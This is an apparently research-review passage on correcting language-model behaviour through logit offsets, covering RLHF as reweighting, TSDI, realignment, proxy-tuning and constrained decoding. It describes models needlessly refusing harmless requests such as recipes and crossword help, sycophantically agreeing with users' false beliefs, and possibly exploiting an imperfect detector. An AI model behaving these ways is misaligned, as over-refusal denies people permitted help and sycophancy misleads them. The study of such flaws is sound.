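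Small batches can be unbalanced by chance. Zhou and colleagues found that about ten inputs were enough for good results. But even when two classes are equally common, a batch of ten will contain at least seven of one class about a third of the time. In this example, an imbalance that large shifts the threshold by 0.8 or more. Averaging over many batches removes this error, but not the error that arises when one class really is more common than the other.

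The correction also makes the decision on one message depend on the other messages in the batch. If abusers flood the platform until 90% of a batch is harmful, the threshold rises to +1.6, and the model misses 34% of the harmful messages instead of 2.3%.

The company can avoid this by estimating the model's preference once, on labeled messages with equal numbers from each class, and using that estimate as a fixed offset until the model, prompt or task changes. It can then calibrate the scores and correct separately for the 2% rate of harmful messages. If it has no labels but knows this rate, it can set the threshold at the 98th percentile of the log-odds, so that the model flags 2% of messages instead of half.

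## Correcting refusal and other behavior through next-token logits

A moderation classifier chooses once between two labels, while a language model writing freely chooses a token from its whole vocabulary hundreds of times, and whether it has refused depends on the whole response. The prior correction still has a close counterpart for language models, because the standard form of alignment training itself corrects the probabilities of responses.

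### Alignment training as a prior correction

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people will prefer. They then train the language model to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ for its response $y$ to prompt $x$, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model as it was before this stage:

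$$\max_\pi\; E_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best possible model therefore multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, a standard result on which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, build their method.

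Now suppose the reward depends only on whether the response refuses. Adding up the probabilities of all refusals, and of all other responses, gives

$$\frac{P^*(\text{refuse}\mid x)}{P^*(\text{comply}\mid x)} = e^{(r_{\text{refuse}}-r_{\text{comply}})/\beta}\;\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{refuse}\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{comply}\mid x)}$$

This is the formula for a new class prior, with the exponential replacing the ratio of new to old prior odds. The refusal log-odds shift by the same amount for every prompt. The relative probabilities of any two refusals stay the same, as do those of any two helpful responses, which corresponds to label shift.

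With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward 0.2 lower for refusing, the offset is −2. This lowers the probability of refusing a harmless request from, for example, 0.50 to 0.12. It also lowers the probability of refusing a harmful request from 0.99 to 0.93, so the model answers 7% of such requests instead of 1%. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the offset is worth having unless a harmful answer is more than 6.4 times as bad as a needless refusal. If only 2% of requests are harmful, this threshold rises to about 310 times.

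Real training only approximates this optimum, and real rewards depend on much more than refusal. The formula also applies to whole responses. If every refusal began with "Sorry" and no other response did, subtracting 2 from that token's logit at the first position would reproduce the correction exactly. Otherwise, token-by-token offsets only approximate it.

### When the reward favors agreement

Training can introduce an error of this kind. One example is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let $m_1(x)$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's agreeing responses, and $m_0(x)$ the average over its other responses, which correct the user. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, so sycophancy rises exactly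 when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

The needed correction is a penalty on agreement, which they derive in closed form:

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and $m_1/m_0$ is 4. Training raises the odds of agreement from 1/4 to 1, so the model agrees 50% of the time. Subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing response lowers the log-odds by $\log 4$, or 1.39, which brings the rate back to the reference model's 20% but no lower. Among all models that agree no more often than the reference model, the corrected model is the closest to the trained model in KL divergence.

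Training can favor agreement even when corrections have a higher average reward. Suppose corrections always receive a reward of 0.5, while agreeing responses receive 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.3. At $\beta = 10$, $m_1$ is 1.03 and $m_0$ is 1.05, so agreement falls slightly. At $\beta = 1$, $m_1$ is 2.9 and $m_0$ is 1.6, so agreement rises, because the rare high rewards dominate the exponential average.

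To measure how often rewards favor agreement in practice, Shapira and colleagues modified factual questions so that the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

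They did not test the penalty itself. It applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer has to know which prompts contain a false belief. Penalizing agreement everywhere would make the model contradict users who are right, much as an offset against refusing also applies to harmful requests. The developer also needs a reliable detector of agreement, because training against an imperfect one may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. Turning the penalty into an offset on tokens would be even harder, since a model can accept a false premise without writing "you're right".

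### Safety debiasing

Refusals are easier to recognize because many start with the same few words. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern in Token-level Safety-Debiased Inference (TSDI), a method that removes a general preference for refusing that safety training introduced.

They trained a copy of Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, first for helpfulness and then for safety. Strong safety training made it refuse harmless requests. When asked for a recipe for cheese bourekas, it apologized and said it was not a professional chef. The training had raised the logits of tokens such as "Sorry", "cannot" and "Unfortunately", even when the prompt was just random words. They deleted nearly 2,000 responses with such openings from the safety data and trained again, but a similar bias remained.

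TSDI estimates the bias as follows:

1. Draw random tokens from the words of exam questions to make a prompt of 10 to 40 tokens and a response of 19 tokens. Repeat until there are 500 such pairs.
2. Run each pair through the model before safety training and the model after it, and record both sets of logits at each of the first 20 response positions.
3. At each position, average the difference between the two sets over the 500 pairs.
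4. When the safety-trained model answers a real prompt, subtract the average for that position from its logits.

With $f_{\text{safe}}$ and $f_{\text{ref}}$ for the logits of the two models, the offset at position $i$ is

$$b_i = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{(x,y)} \bigl[f_{\text{safe}}(x, y_{1:i-1}) - f_{\text{ref}}(x, y_{1:i-1})\bigr]$$

and the corrected logits are $f_{\text{safe}} - b_i$. Each $b_i$ contains one number for every token in the vocabulary. After the 20th token, the model runs without correction.

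TSDI resembles domain-context calibration, which also feeds the model random words. Domain-context calibration subtracts the model's whole preference among a few labels. Over a full vocabulary, this would remove the preference for common words and ordinary grammar along with the bias. TSDI avoids this by subtracting only what safety training changed.

Suppose safety training raised the logit of "Sorry" by 4 on random prompts, by 4 on the recipe request and by 9 on a request for a stranger's home address. Subtracting the 4 measured on random prompts leaves an increase of 0 for the recipe and 5 for the address, so the model can still refuse to give the address. The random prompts have to be unrelated to the topics of the safety training, because estimating the bias on harmful prompts would also remove the wanted refusals.

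Tran and colleagues measured helpfulness by having GPT-4 compare responses with those of the starting model. For one strongly trained model, TSDI raised the win rate from 0.59 to 0.67. The table compares the corrected model with the starting model and two earlier models: SACPO, which used the same two-stage training, and the second version of Beaver, which was trained with Safe RLHF. The safety rows show the share of responses to harmful prompts that an automatic classifier labeled safe.

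| | Starting model | SACPO | Beaver 2.0 | With TSDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness win rate | 0.500 | 0.682 | 0.403 | 0.671 |
| Safe: adult content | 0.299 | 0.559 | 0.779 | 0.765 |
| Safe: privacy | 0.228 | 0.941 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Safe: security threats | 0.294 | 0.882 | 0.974 | 0.974 |

The corrected model is almost as helpful as SACPO and almost as safe as Beaver 2.0, even though an offset only moves a threshold. Strong safety training probably made the model better at separating harmful from harmless requests, but also more likely to refuse all requests. The offset removed some of this general tendency to refuse and left the improved separation in place.

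TSDI also gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than Self-reminder and SafeDecoding. Self-reminder adds safety instructions to the prompt, which made the models safer but did not improve the trade-off. SafeDecoding combines the logits of the models before and after safety training for the first few tokens. It kept the models helpful but left their safety on adult content very low.

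The offset was better at removing apologies than at producing help. The share of responses without phrases such as "I'm sorry" rose much more consistently than the win rate, which improved least for the models that had been least helpful. When one user asked for help with a first crossword, the model without the offset apologized and declined. With the offset, it praised crosswords as exercise for the brain, then wrote "Unfortunately, I can't provide any assistance with solving a specific crossword puzzle" and added some generic tips. The opening sentence is about 20 tokens long, so the refusal resumed roughly where the offset stopped. Applying the offset to more tokens might not help, though, since applying it to only the first five or ten had worked about as well as applying it to 20.

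All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter starting model. The significance tests used repeated runs of TSDI on the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the models were trained again. Models that reason before answering pose a further problem because their first 20 tokens are reasoning, and the reasoning may already point to a refusal by the time the answer starts.

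TSDI needs the logits of both models to estimate the bias, but afterwards it needs only those of the safety-trained model. It adds almost no computation to generating text.

### Turning alignment up or down

The TSDI offset is the same for every prompt. Decoding-time realignment instead runs the reference and aligned models side by side and uses the difference between their logits, which changes with the prompt and every token.

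The method follows from the formula for the optimum. Up to a constant, $e^{r/\beta}$ equals $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Raising it to the power $\lambda$ gives $e^{\lambda r/\beta}$, the factor for a model trained with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$. (This $\lambda$ is a strength setting and has nothing to do with the penalty on agreement.) The realigned model is therefore

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]^\lambda$$

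Applied one token at a time, as an approximation, this becomes a weighted sum of logits:

$$z = z_{\text{ref}} + \lambda\,(z_{\text{aligned}} - z_{\text{ref}})$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the reference model, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the aligned model. A value of 0.5 halves every change that alignment training made to the logits, and a value of 2 doubles it.

Halving every change isn't always the best way to reduce refusals. The table shows an invented example of a single choice between refusing and complying, with refusal probabilities in brackets. The constant offset of −1.5 gives the harmless request the same refusal probability as realignment does.

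| | Reference log-odds | Aligned | Realigned, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Aligned with constant offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | −3 (5%) | 0 (50%) | −1.5 (18%) | −1.5 (18%) |
| Harmful request | −1 (27%) | 4.6 (99%) | 1.8 (86%) | 3.1 (96%) |

The constant offset does better here because alignment training had raised the log-odds of refusal more for the harmful request than for the harmless one, so halving the change lowers those log-odds more for the harmful request. Realignment would do better if training had raised refusal of harmless requests more than refusal of harmful ones.

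Liu, Guo and colleagues tested whether realignment matches retraining with a different penalty. In a toy task, the reward was highest for summaries of a certain length, and realigned and retrained models wrote summaries of similar lengths. In a more realistic task, the models summarized Reddit posts, and Google's PaLM 2 judged 1,000 of the summaries. Realigned and retrained models again performed similarly, even at values of $\lambda$ well above 1. At some of those values, they beat the original aligned model, which suggests that its penalty had been too strong.

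Their evidence on refusal is a single example with Zephyr-7B, a chat model. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the model gave instructions at $\lambda = 0$. At 1/6, it condemned crime but then offered a general overview. At 1, it advised against the idea, and at 10, its warning was incoherent, with words run together. Very high values also caused problems when the model had to rewrite arguments as prose. At $\lambda = 2$, it stopped inventing content, but at 5, it copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters.

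Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Averaging the two models' weights avoids this overhead but performs worse. To reduce the overhead, Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest using the method to try several values of $\lambda$ and find the most promising penalty, then retraining the model once at that setting.

### Borrowing the change from a smaller model

Realignment requires an aligned version of the model, which may not exist. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, take the change from a smaller pair of models. At each token, proxy-tuning adds the difference between a small tuned model and the same small model before tuning:

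$$z = z_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{small, tuned}} - z_{\text{small, untuned}})$$

The main tests used $\alpha = 1$. The method assumes that tuning would change the large model's logits roughly as it changed the small model's. All three models must share a vocabulary, and the large model's logits must be available for every token, though its weights can stay private.

The table gives results in percent for Llama-2-70B, with the 7-billion-parameter versions as the small pair. The win rate is the share of responses that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. In the toxicity test, the prompt is a list of hateful statements that the model should decline to continue.

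| Test | Small tuned model alone | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open instructions, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic problems | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic responses (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, open answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

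Liu, Han and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned model. It closed 53% of the gap on arithmetic and all of it on toxicity, and it did better than direct tuning on open-ended answers to misleading questions. Proxy-tuning seems to transfer a way of responding more fully than it transfers skill. In arithmetic solutions, it raised the probabilities of tokens that set up a calculation more than those of tokens that gave the result. On misleading questions, the tokens it promoted most included "common", as in "is a common myth", and "provide", as in "I cannot provide".

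The comparison with the small tuned model matters because proxy tuning already requires running that model. The proxy-tuned 70B model outperformed it on instructions and arithmetic, but on programming tasks the proxy-tuned models usually did worse than the small one. The small programming model solved 68.9% of one set of problems, while proxy-tuned models of 13 and 70 billion parameters solved 65.7% and 70.7%. On another set, the small model solved 53.6% and the proxy-tuned ones 42.8% and 50.6%.

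The strength $\alpha$ affects how often the model declines to answer. On misleading questions, answers became steadily more truthful as $\alpha$ rose from 0.2 to 2, but were most informative at 0.4. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that heavier tuning makes the model decline more often. A developer whose model refuses needlessly could therefore try a lower $\alpha$, though its answers would be somewhat less truthful.

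Proxy-tuning changed the top token at 14% to 25% of positions, most often near the start of the response. But applying it only to the first few tokens worked poorly, because the untuned model then tended to repeat itself endlessly. TSDI can stop after 20 tokens because it corrects a model that can already hold a conversation.

Running the three models in turn took about 2.4 times as long as running a tuned 13B model, and about 1.5 times as long as running a tuned 70B model. Running them in parallel on separate processors removed most of the delay in an early trial. With commercial services, limited access to next-token probabilities is a bigger obstacle than time. GPT-3.5 returned only its five most probable tokens, so Liu, Han and colleagues could correct only multiple-choice answers. They trained a small model on news articles retrieved for the test questions and used it to raise GPT-3.5's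 accuracy on recent events from 54.2% to 56.5%.

### Learning the offsets from examples

Proxy-tuning takes its offsets from a pair of models that someone trained for another purpose. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, train a small language model specifically to correct the large one. Their Plugin model multiplies the large model's probability for each token, $b_k$, by the small model's, $r_k$, and renormalizes:

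$$p_k = \frac{b_k\,r_k}{\sum_j b_j\,r_j}, \qquad\text{or in logits}\qquad z'_k = z_k + \log r_k$$

The offset $r_k$ changes at every step because the small model takes the preceding text as input. If it were constant, this would be a prior correction for tokens that are more or less common in the new task. Training updates only the small model, minimizing the log loss of the combined prediction on examples of the desired text.

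They derive this from the theory of label noise, which deals with wrong labels in training data. They treat the next tokens in the new task's text as the right labels, and the large model as having learned from data in which another process replaced them. A matrix $T$ gives the probability that right token $i$ appears as token $j$. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $T$ has ten billion entries, too many to estimate, so they keep only the diagonal.

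That step weakens the derivation. Each row of $T$ must add up to one, so if only the diagonal entries can be nonzero, they must all be one, which means no token was ever replaced. The Plugin model makes more sense as a flexible set of learned offsets than as a correction for label noise. Its convergence theorem requires an amount of data that grows with the fourth power of the vocabulary size, which is $10^{20}$ for 100,000 tokens, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the model works in practice.

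The argument depends on the experimental results. The tasks were to describe restaurants, people and Adidas products, and to write sentences from given words. The table shows how closely Llama-3.1-8B's output matched human-written text, as measured by ROUGE-L, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Restaurants | People | Sentences | Adidas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.500 | 0.398 | 0.249 | 0.149 |
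| Three examples in the prompt | 0.513 | 0.465 | 0.312 | 0.141 |
| Small model alone | 0.410 | 0.288 | 0.340 | 0.175 |
| Weighted average of the probabilities | 0.518 | 0.466 | 0.298 | 0.156 |
| Temperature chosen for each input | 0.503 | 0.462 | 0.330 | 0.163 |
| Plugin | 0.525 | 0.487 | 0.504 | 0.176 |

The Plugin model scored highest on all four tasks, by a wide margin on the sentence task. On the Adidas texts, its lead over the small model alone was within the variation between runs. With the older GPT2-M as the large model, the small model alone scored higher than Plugin on the restaurant task by this measure (0.390 against 0.373).

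The temperature row should be identical to the first row, because Hiranandani and colleagues write that every method always chose the most probable token, and a temperature can't change which token that is. The large differences between the two rows suggest that the methods did not all run under the same conditions, which makes the other comparisons less certain too.

None of the tasks involved refusal, and matching the style of a product description is a different problem than distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer could train the small model on good refusals and good answers, but that model would itself have to recognize harmful requests from the text. The method needs the large model's full logits at each step and time to run the small model.

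PALC, which Lee and In (2026), in *PALC*, propose, avoids a second language model. A small network compresses the large model's hidden states and produces a set of token offsets for each position, so that in outline

$$z' = z + \alpha\,g(h)$$

where $h$ stands for the hidden states, $g$ for the small network and $\alpha$ for a single strength setting that the developer can adjust without retraining. Lee and In report that PALC outperforms most methods that align a model while it generates text, at close to the speed of the uncorrected model. They also found that the compression could be severe without losing much, which they take as a sign that human preferences vary in only a few directions.

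PALC changes only the logits, but it has to read the hidden states, so someone who receives only logits from a service can't use it. Reading the hidden states lets the network use information that is missing from the refusal log-odds. If the hidden states distinguish a chemistry student's question from a poisoner's, PALC could lower the refusal logits for the student and raise them for the poisoner.

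### Comparing the methods on needless refusals

The methods differ a good deal in what they demand of the developer.

| Method | Correction to the logits | Access needed while generating | Extra cost of generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSDI | Fixed for each token and position | Full logits | Almost none |
| Realignment | Scaled difference between aligned and reference model | Full logits of both models | Double the time and memory |
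| Proxy-tuning | Difference between two small models | Full logits, and both small models | 1.5 to 2.4 times the time if run in turn |
| Plugin | Learned from examples and the preceding text | Full logits | One small model |
| PALC | Learned from the hidden states | Hidden states and logits | Little |

Only TSDI was directly tested for reducing needless refusals while keeping the model safe. The evidence for realignment and proxy-tuning mostly concerns general quality or making an untuned model safer, which is the opposite task. A method that adds refusals well can still be poor at removing unnecessary ones.

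A fair test would set the strength of each method so that all refuse the same share of harmful requests, then count how many harmless requests get a useful answer. People, or a judge whose errors people have measured, should read the whole response, because counting apologies would have scored the crossword reply as a success. The test should also include, as a baseline, a constant offset on the opening tokens of refusals. The offset takes almost no effort or compute, so a method that needs a second model or access to the hidden states has to beat it to justify the added complexity.

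## Checking whether token corrections add up to the intended response

In the refusal example, a lower reward for refusing divided the odds of refusal by $e^2$, or about 7.4. That correction applies to whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "cannot" at every position approximates the correction poorly. The offset applies three times to a refusal that uses the word three times and not at all to one that avoids it. It also penalizes a helpful answer explaining that shops cannot refund opened software. Some token offsets do reproduce the whole-response correction, but they depend on the preceding text.

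### The exact rule for each token

The optimum of alignment training multiplies the reference probability of each response $y$ by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the model has written the text $c$ and now has to choose the next token, $v$. Let $M(cv)$ be the average of that factor over all the ways the reference model might continue from there:

$$M(cv) = E_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\,cv)}\bigl[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\bigr]$$

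Adding up the corrected probabilities of all responses that begin with $c$ and then $v$ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x,c)\,M(cv)$, up to a constant. Dividing by the sum of the same expression over all possible next tokens $u$ gives the probability of $v$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x)$ cancels:

$$\pi^*(v \mid x,c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x,c)\,M(cv)}{\sum_u \pi_{\text{ref}}(u \mid x,c)\,M(cu)}$$

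The exact offset for token $v$ is therefore $\log M(cv)$. In the refusal example, the factor is 0.135 for a refusal and 1 for any other response. The table applies the rule to some invented openings.

| Text including the new token | Continuations that refuse | Exact offset for that token |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 99% | −1.94 |
| "I" | 30% | −0.30 |
| "I can't" | 95% | −1.72 |
| "I can" | 5% | −0.04 |
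| "Sure" | 0% | 0 |

Once the model has written "I can't help with that", every possible next token leads to a refusal. All of them get the same offset of −2, so their probabilities don't change. The correction changes probabilities only where the choice of token affects the chance of a refusal.

The denominator in the rule equals $M(c)$, because it averages over everything that can follow $c$. Each token's probability therefore changes by a factor of $M(cv)/M(c)$. Multiplying these factors over a whole response cancels every $M$ except the first and the last, which leaves the intended $e^{r/\beta}$ divided by a constant. The token corrections therefore add up to the intended response, provided that each one accounts for the possible continuations.

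Computing $M$ exactly is usually impossible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token continuations. Practical methods estimate $M$ or leave it out.

### Masking invalid tokens

Leaving it out causes errors even in simple cases. Suppose a model writes three random bits, and a developer wants only strings with exactly one 1. The three valid strings, 100, 010 and 001, were equally likely to begin with, so each should now have probability 1/3.

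The common method is to block any token that makes a valid string impossible and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Both values are possible for the first bit, so the model writes 1 half the time, and the other two bits then have to be 0. If it writes 0 first, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second bit determines the third. The model therefore produces 100 with probability 1/2, and 010 and 001 with probability 1/4 each.

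For a strict requirement like this one, $e^{r/\beta}$ is 1 for valid strings and 0 for invalid ones, so $M$ is the chance that the string will be valid. That chance is 1/4 after a first bit of 1 and 1/2 after a 0. The exact rule therefore makes 0 twice as likely as 1 for the first bit, and all three strings get probability 1/3. Masking ignores this difference because it checks only whether a valid ending exists. The distortion grows with length. With ten bits, masking gives the string that starts with 1 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/10, and the last two strings 1/512 each.

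The same problem affects software that forces language models to write valid code or data. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes JSON, a common data format in which every opening brace needs a closing one. The software always allows another opening brace, because later text could still close it. The model can therefore keep opening braces until it reaches its length limit, which leaves the output invalid.

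### Temperature on tokens and on whole responses

Temperature has the same weakness. Suppose a response begins with token A with probability 0.6 or token B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, and only one can follow B. Each of the ten responses that begin with A then has probability 0.06, while the one that begins with B has probability 0.4.

A temperature of 0.5 squares probabilities and rescales them. When it is applied to whole responses, the ten A responses have a total weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and the B response has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so B gets 82% of the probability. When it is applied to each token, the weights are 0.6² for A and 0.4² for B, so A gets 69%. No positive token temperature can make B more likely than A.

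The difference comes from the rescaling after the first token. The squared probabilities of the ten endings after A add up to 0.1, while the squared probability of the single ending after B is 1. Scaling token by token divides by these sums, which removes A's tenfold disadvantage. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) states more generally that a single token temperature reproduces a whole-response temperature only if these sums are the same for every text the model might have written so far.

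*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) gives an example in which a model chooses a household robot's next action. The model assigns a probability of 0.3 each to "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", and the remaining 0.1 to irrelevant answers. Lowering the temperature should remove the irrelevant answers and leave the three actions equally likely. But two of the actions begin with "tap", which makes it a more likely first token than "close", so a low token temperature also removes "close door".

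They therefore fine-tuned the model to imitate the effect of applying a temperature to whole responses. They trained it on ordinary text, giving more weight to passages that the original model finds probable. The weight for a passage $y$ is proportional to $p(y)^{(1-T)/T}$, which can vary enormously between long passages. To keep training stable, they capped the weights and, for GPT-2, based them on only about eight tokens at a time.

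The benefits were modest. On analogy questions in which several choices began with the same word, the method raised the largest GPT-2 model's accuracy from 29.0% to 31.7% but lowered the smallest model's from 27.5% to 23.0%. For the two larger models, it gave a better trade-off between the text's likelihood and its repetitiveness. However, the text scored only 0.41 on MAUVE, an automatic measure of similarity to human writing, compared with 0.76 without any temperature change.

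Raising the token temperature can even make text less varied. Mattei and Loureiro prove this with a model that writes two bits. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second bit is also 1 with probability 0.51, but after a 0 it is almost always 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the entropy of the two-bit text (its average unpredictability) is 1.55 bits. Raising the temperature to 0.5 lowers it to 1.52 bits, because the model starts with a 1 less often and so reaches the unpredictable second bit less often. The effect is tiny here, and they leave open how much it matters for real language models. Raising a whole-response temperature, by contrast, always raises the entropy.

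### How large the gap can become

Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, study methods that remove improbable tokens at each step. Local normalization rescales the surviving probabilities after every token. Global normalization removes the same tokens but rescales only once, over all complete texts, so the surviving texts keep their relative probabilities. For texts of at most $n$ tokens, they prove that the KL divergence between the two results, in either direction, is at most

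$$n \log \frac{1}{p_{\min}}$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest share of probability that survives at any step. If at least 90% always survives, the limit is 0.105 per token, or 54 for a text of 512 tokens. They also prove that for some models the gap really does grow in proportion to the length.

A similar argument applies to fixed offsets. If a correction subtracts $b$ from some logits and leaves the others alone, each rescaling changes the probabilities by a factor between 1 and $e^b$. The gap between rescaling at every token and rescaling once is therefore at most $b$ per token. This limit is much smaller in total for a correction that stops after 20 tokens, as TSDI does, than for one that runs for 500. The shorter correction can still miss its target, because a fixed offset does not account for how the chance of refusal depends on the text.

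### Errors that build up in long responses

Small errors can also accumulate because the model's output becomes part of its input. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen, et al., 2019) measured this with the effective number of plausible next words, which is the exponential of the entropy. GPT-2's log loss on human text corresponded to 23.7 plausible words, but the number rose to 61.2 in long texts it generated. It also rose by 23% to 66% in the three other models tested.

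They give an extreme example of how a model with an excellent log loss can write bad text. Imagine a perfect model of English, except that at each word it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. On human text, this flaw barely raises the model's log loss, because the preceding words rule out an earlier switch. But when the model writes 1,000 words of its own, about 37% of them will be random on average.

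Their correction raises the model's probability for each whole text to the power $1+\alpha$ and rescales, which amounts to applying a temperature of $1/(1+\alpha)$ to whole texts. They prove that fitting $\alpha$ to human text brings the entropy of the generated text into line with the model's log loss, without increasing that loss. But the rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts, so nobody can compute it exactly.

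The practical version makes a token less likely if choosing it would leave the model more uncertain about the next token. With an LSTM, an older kind of language model, this lowered the effective number of words in long texts by almost 20. Finding that uncertainty takes a separate run of the model for each candidate token, so the method needs a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large.

Larger models don't necessarily drift less. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports the average entropy at each step over 5,000 generated texts per model. Entropy stayed level on human text but kept rising on the models' own text. It rose about as fast in large models as in small ones for encyclopedia articles and stories, but more slowly in the larger models for programming problems.

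Wrong answers can accumulate in the same way. With 99% accuracy at each step and independent errors, a model has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that errors aren't independent, because models make more mistakes when their earlier ones are still in the context. Removing all but the most recent turns helped, but only because the test task didn't depend on earlier turns. Asking a model to check its own work didn't fully solve the problem, and taking a majority vote over several answers hardly helped.

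*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes related work in which models looked up numbers and kept a running total. Earlier errors led to later ones in models of all sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but not when the models reasoned before answering. The difficulty of each step also matters. In the paper's own task, the model writes down a counter and adds one each time, and the counter stayed accurate where the running total had not.

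If developers test an output-layer fix by having the model predict the next token of existing text, the model never has to continue from its own corrected output. A correction that works for one token can then pass the test even if it leads the model into unfamiliar text as it keeps writing. The diffusion models similarly lost most single-pass repairs while writing a full answer.

### Resampling partial responses

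One remedy is to write several responses at once and use weights to undo the distortion. Dang and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which works as follows:

1. Start several copies of the response, called particles, and add one token to each with the ordinary token correction.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by the share of probability that survived the mask at that step.
3. Draw a new set of particles at random in proportion to the weights, so that some disappear and others continue in several copies.
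4. Repeat until the responses are complete.

The three-bit example shows why these weights are right. For 100, the mask removes half the probability at the second bit and half at the third, so the weight is 1/4. For each of the other two strings, the mask removes half only at the third bit, so the weight is 1/2. Multiplying each string's probability under masking by its weight gives 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 for 100 and 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 for each of the others. After rescaling, each string has the intended probability of 1/3.

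With one particle, the correction has no effect because there is nothing to choose between. With more particles, the result approaches the intended distribution, but each particle takes as much computation as generating another response. Dang and colleagues tried to reduce the number of particles needed by estimating $M$. They trained a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text, to imitate the language model, and used it to calculate the chance of a valid ending from any point.

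The table shows the percentage of 500 database questions for which Llama-3.1-8B wrote a correct query.

| Token choice | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block tokens with no valid ending | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Block tokens with no valid ending within the length limit | 59.0 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| Also use the estimated chance of a valid ending | 56.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |

Most of the gain came from having more particles. With four or eight particles, the methods differ by at most about three points, and each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The length limit had a clearer benefit in another task, writing function calls in JSON. With 16 particles, ordinary masking gave valid output 95.4% of the time, and masking with the length limit always did.

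Both kinds of masking slowed generation by at most 10% per token. With estimates of the chance of a valid ending, generation took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model. Training that model took a few hours on one GPU.

### Learning the value of each token

A mask can't define the right responses for a softer goal, such as fewer needless refusals. A developer can instead train a second model to predict from a partial response how good the finished response will be. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train such a value model on complete responses scored by a reward model. At each step, the value model scores the most probable next tokens, and a higher score raises a token's logit.

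Even with a perfect value model, this only approximates the exact rule, because it uses the expected reward instead of the logarithm of the expected exponential. In the sycophancy example, agreeing responses usually earned a reward of 0 but occasionally 3. For a token that leads to those responses, the expected reward gives an offset of 0.3 at $\beta = 1$, but the exact offset is 1.07. The two offsets are equal when all continuations from a token have the same reward.

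The training method loosens the connection further, because it requires only that the average of the predicted values across a response match that response's reward. The individual values don't have to match the expected reward at each position. The method still worked better in the paper's tests than training every position to predict the final reward, which tended to produce almost the same value at every position.

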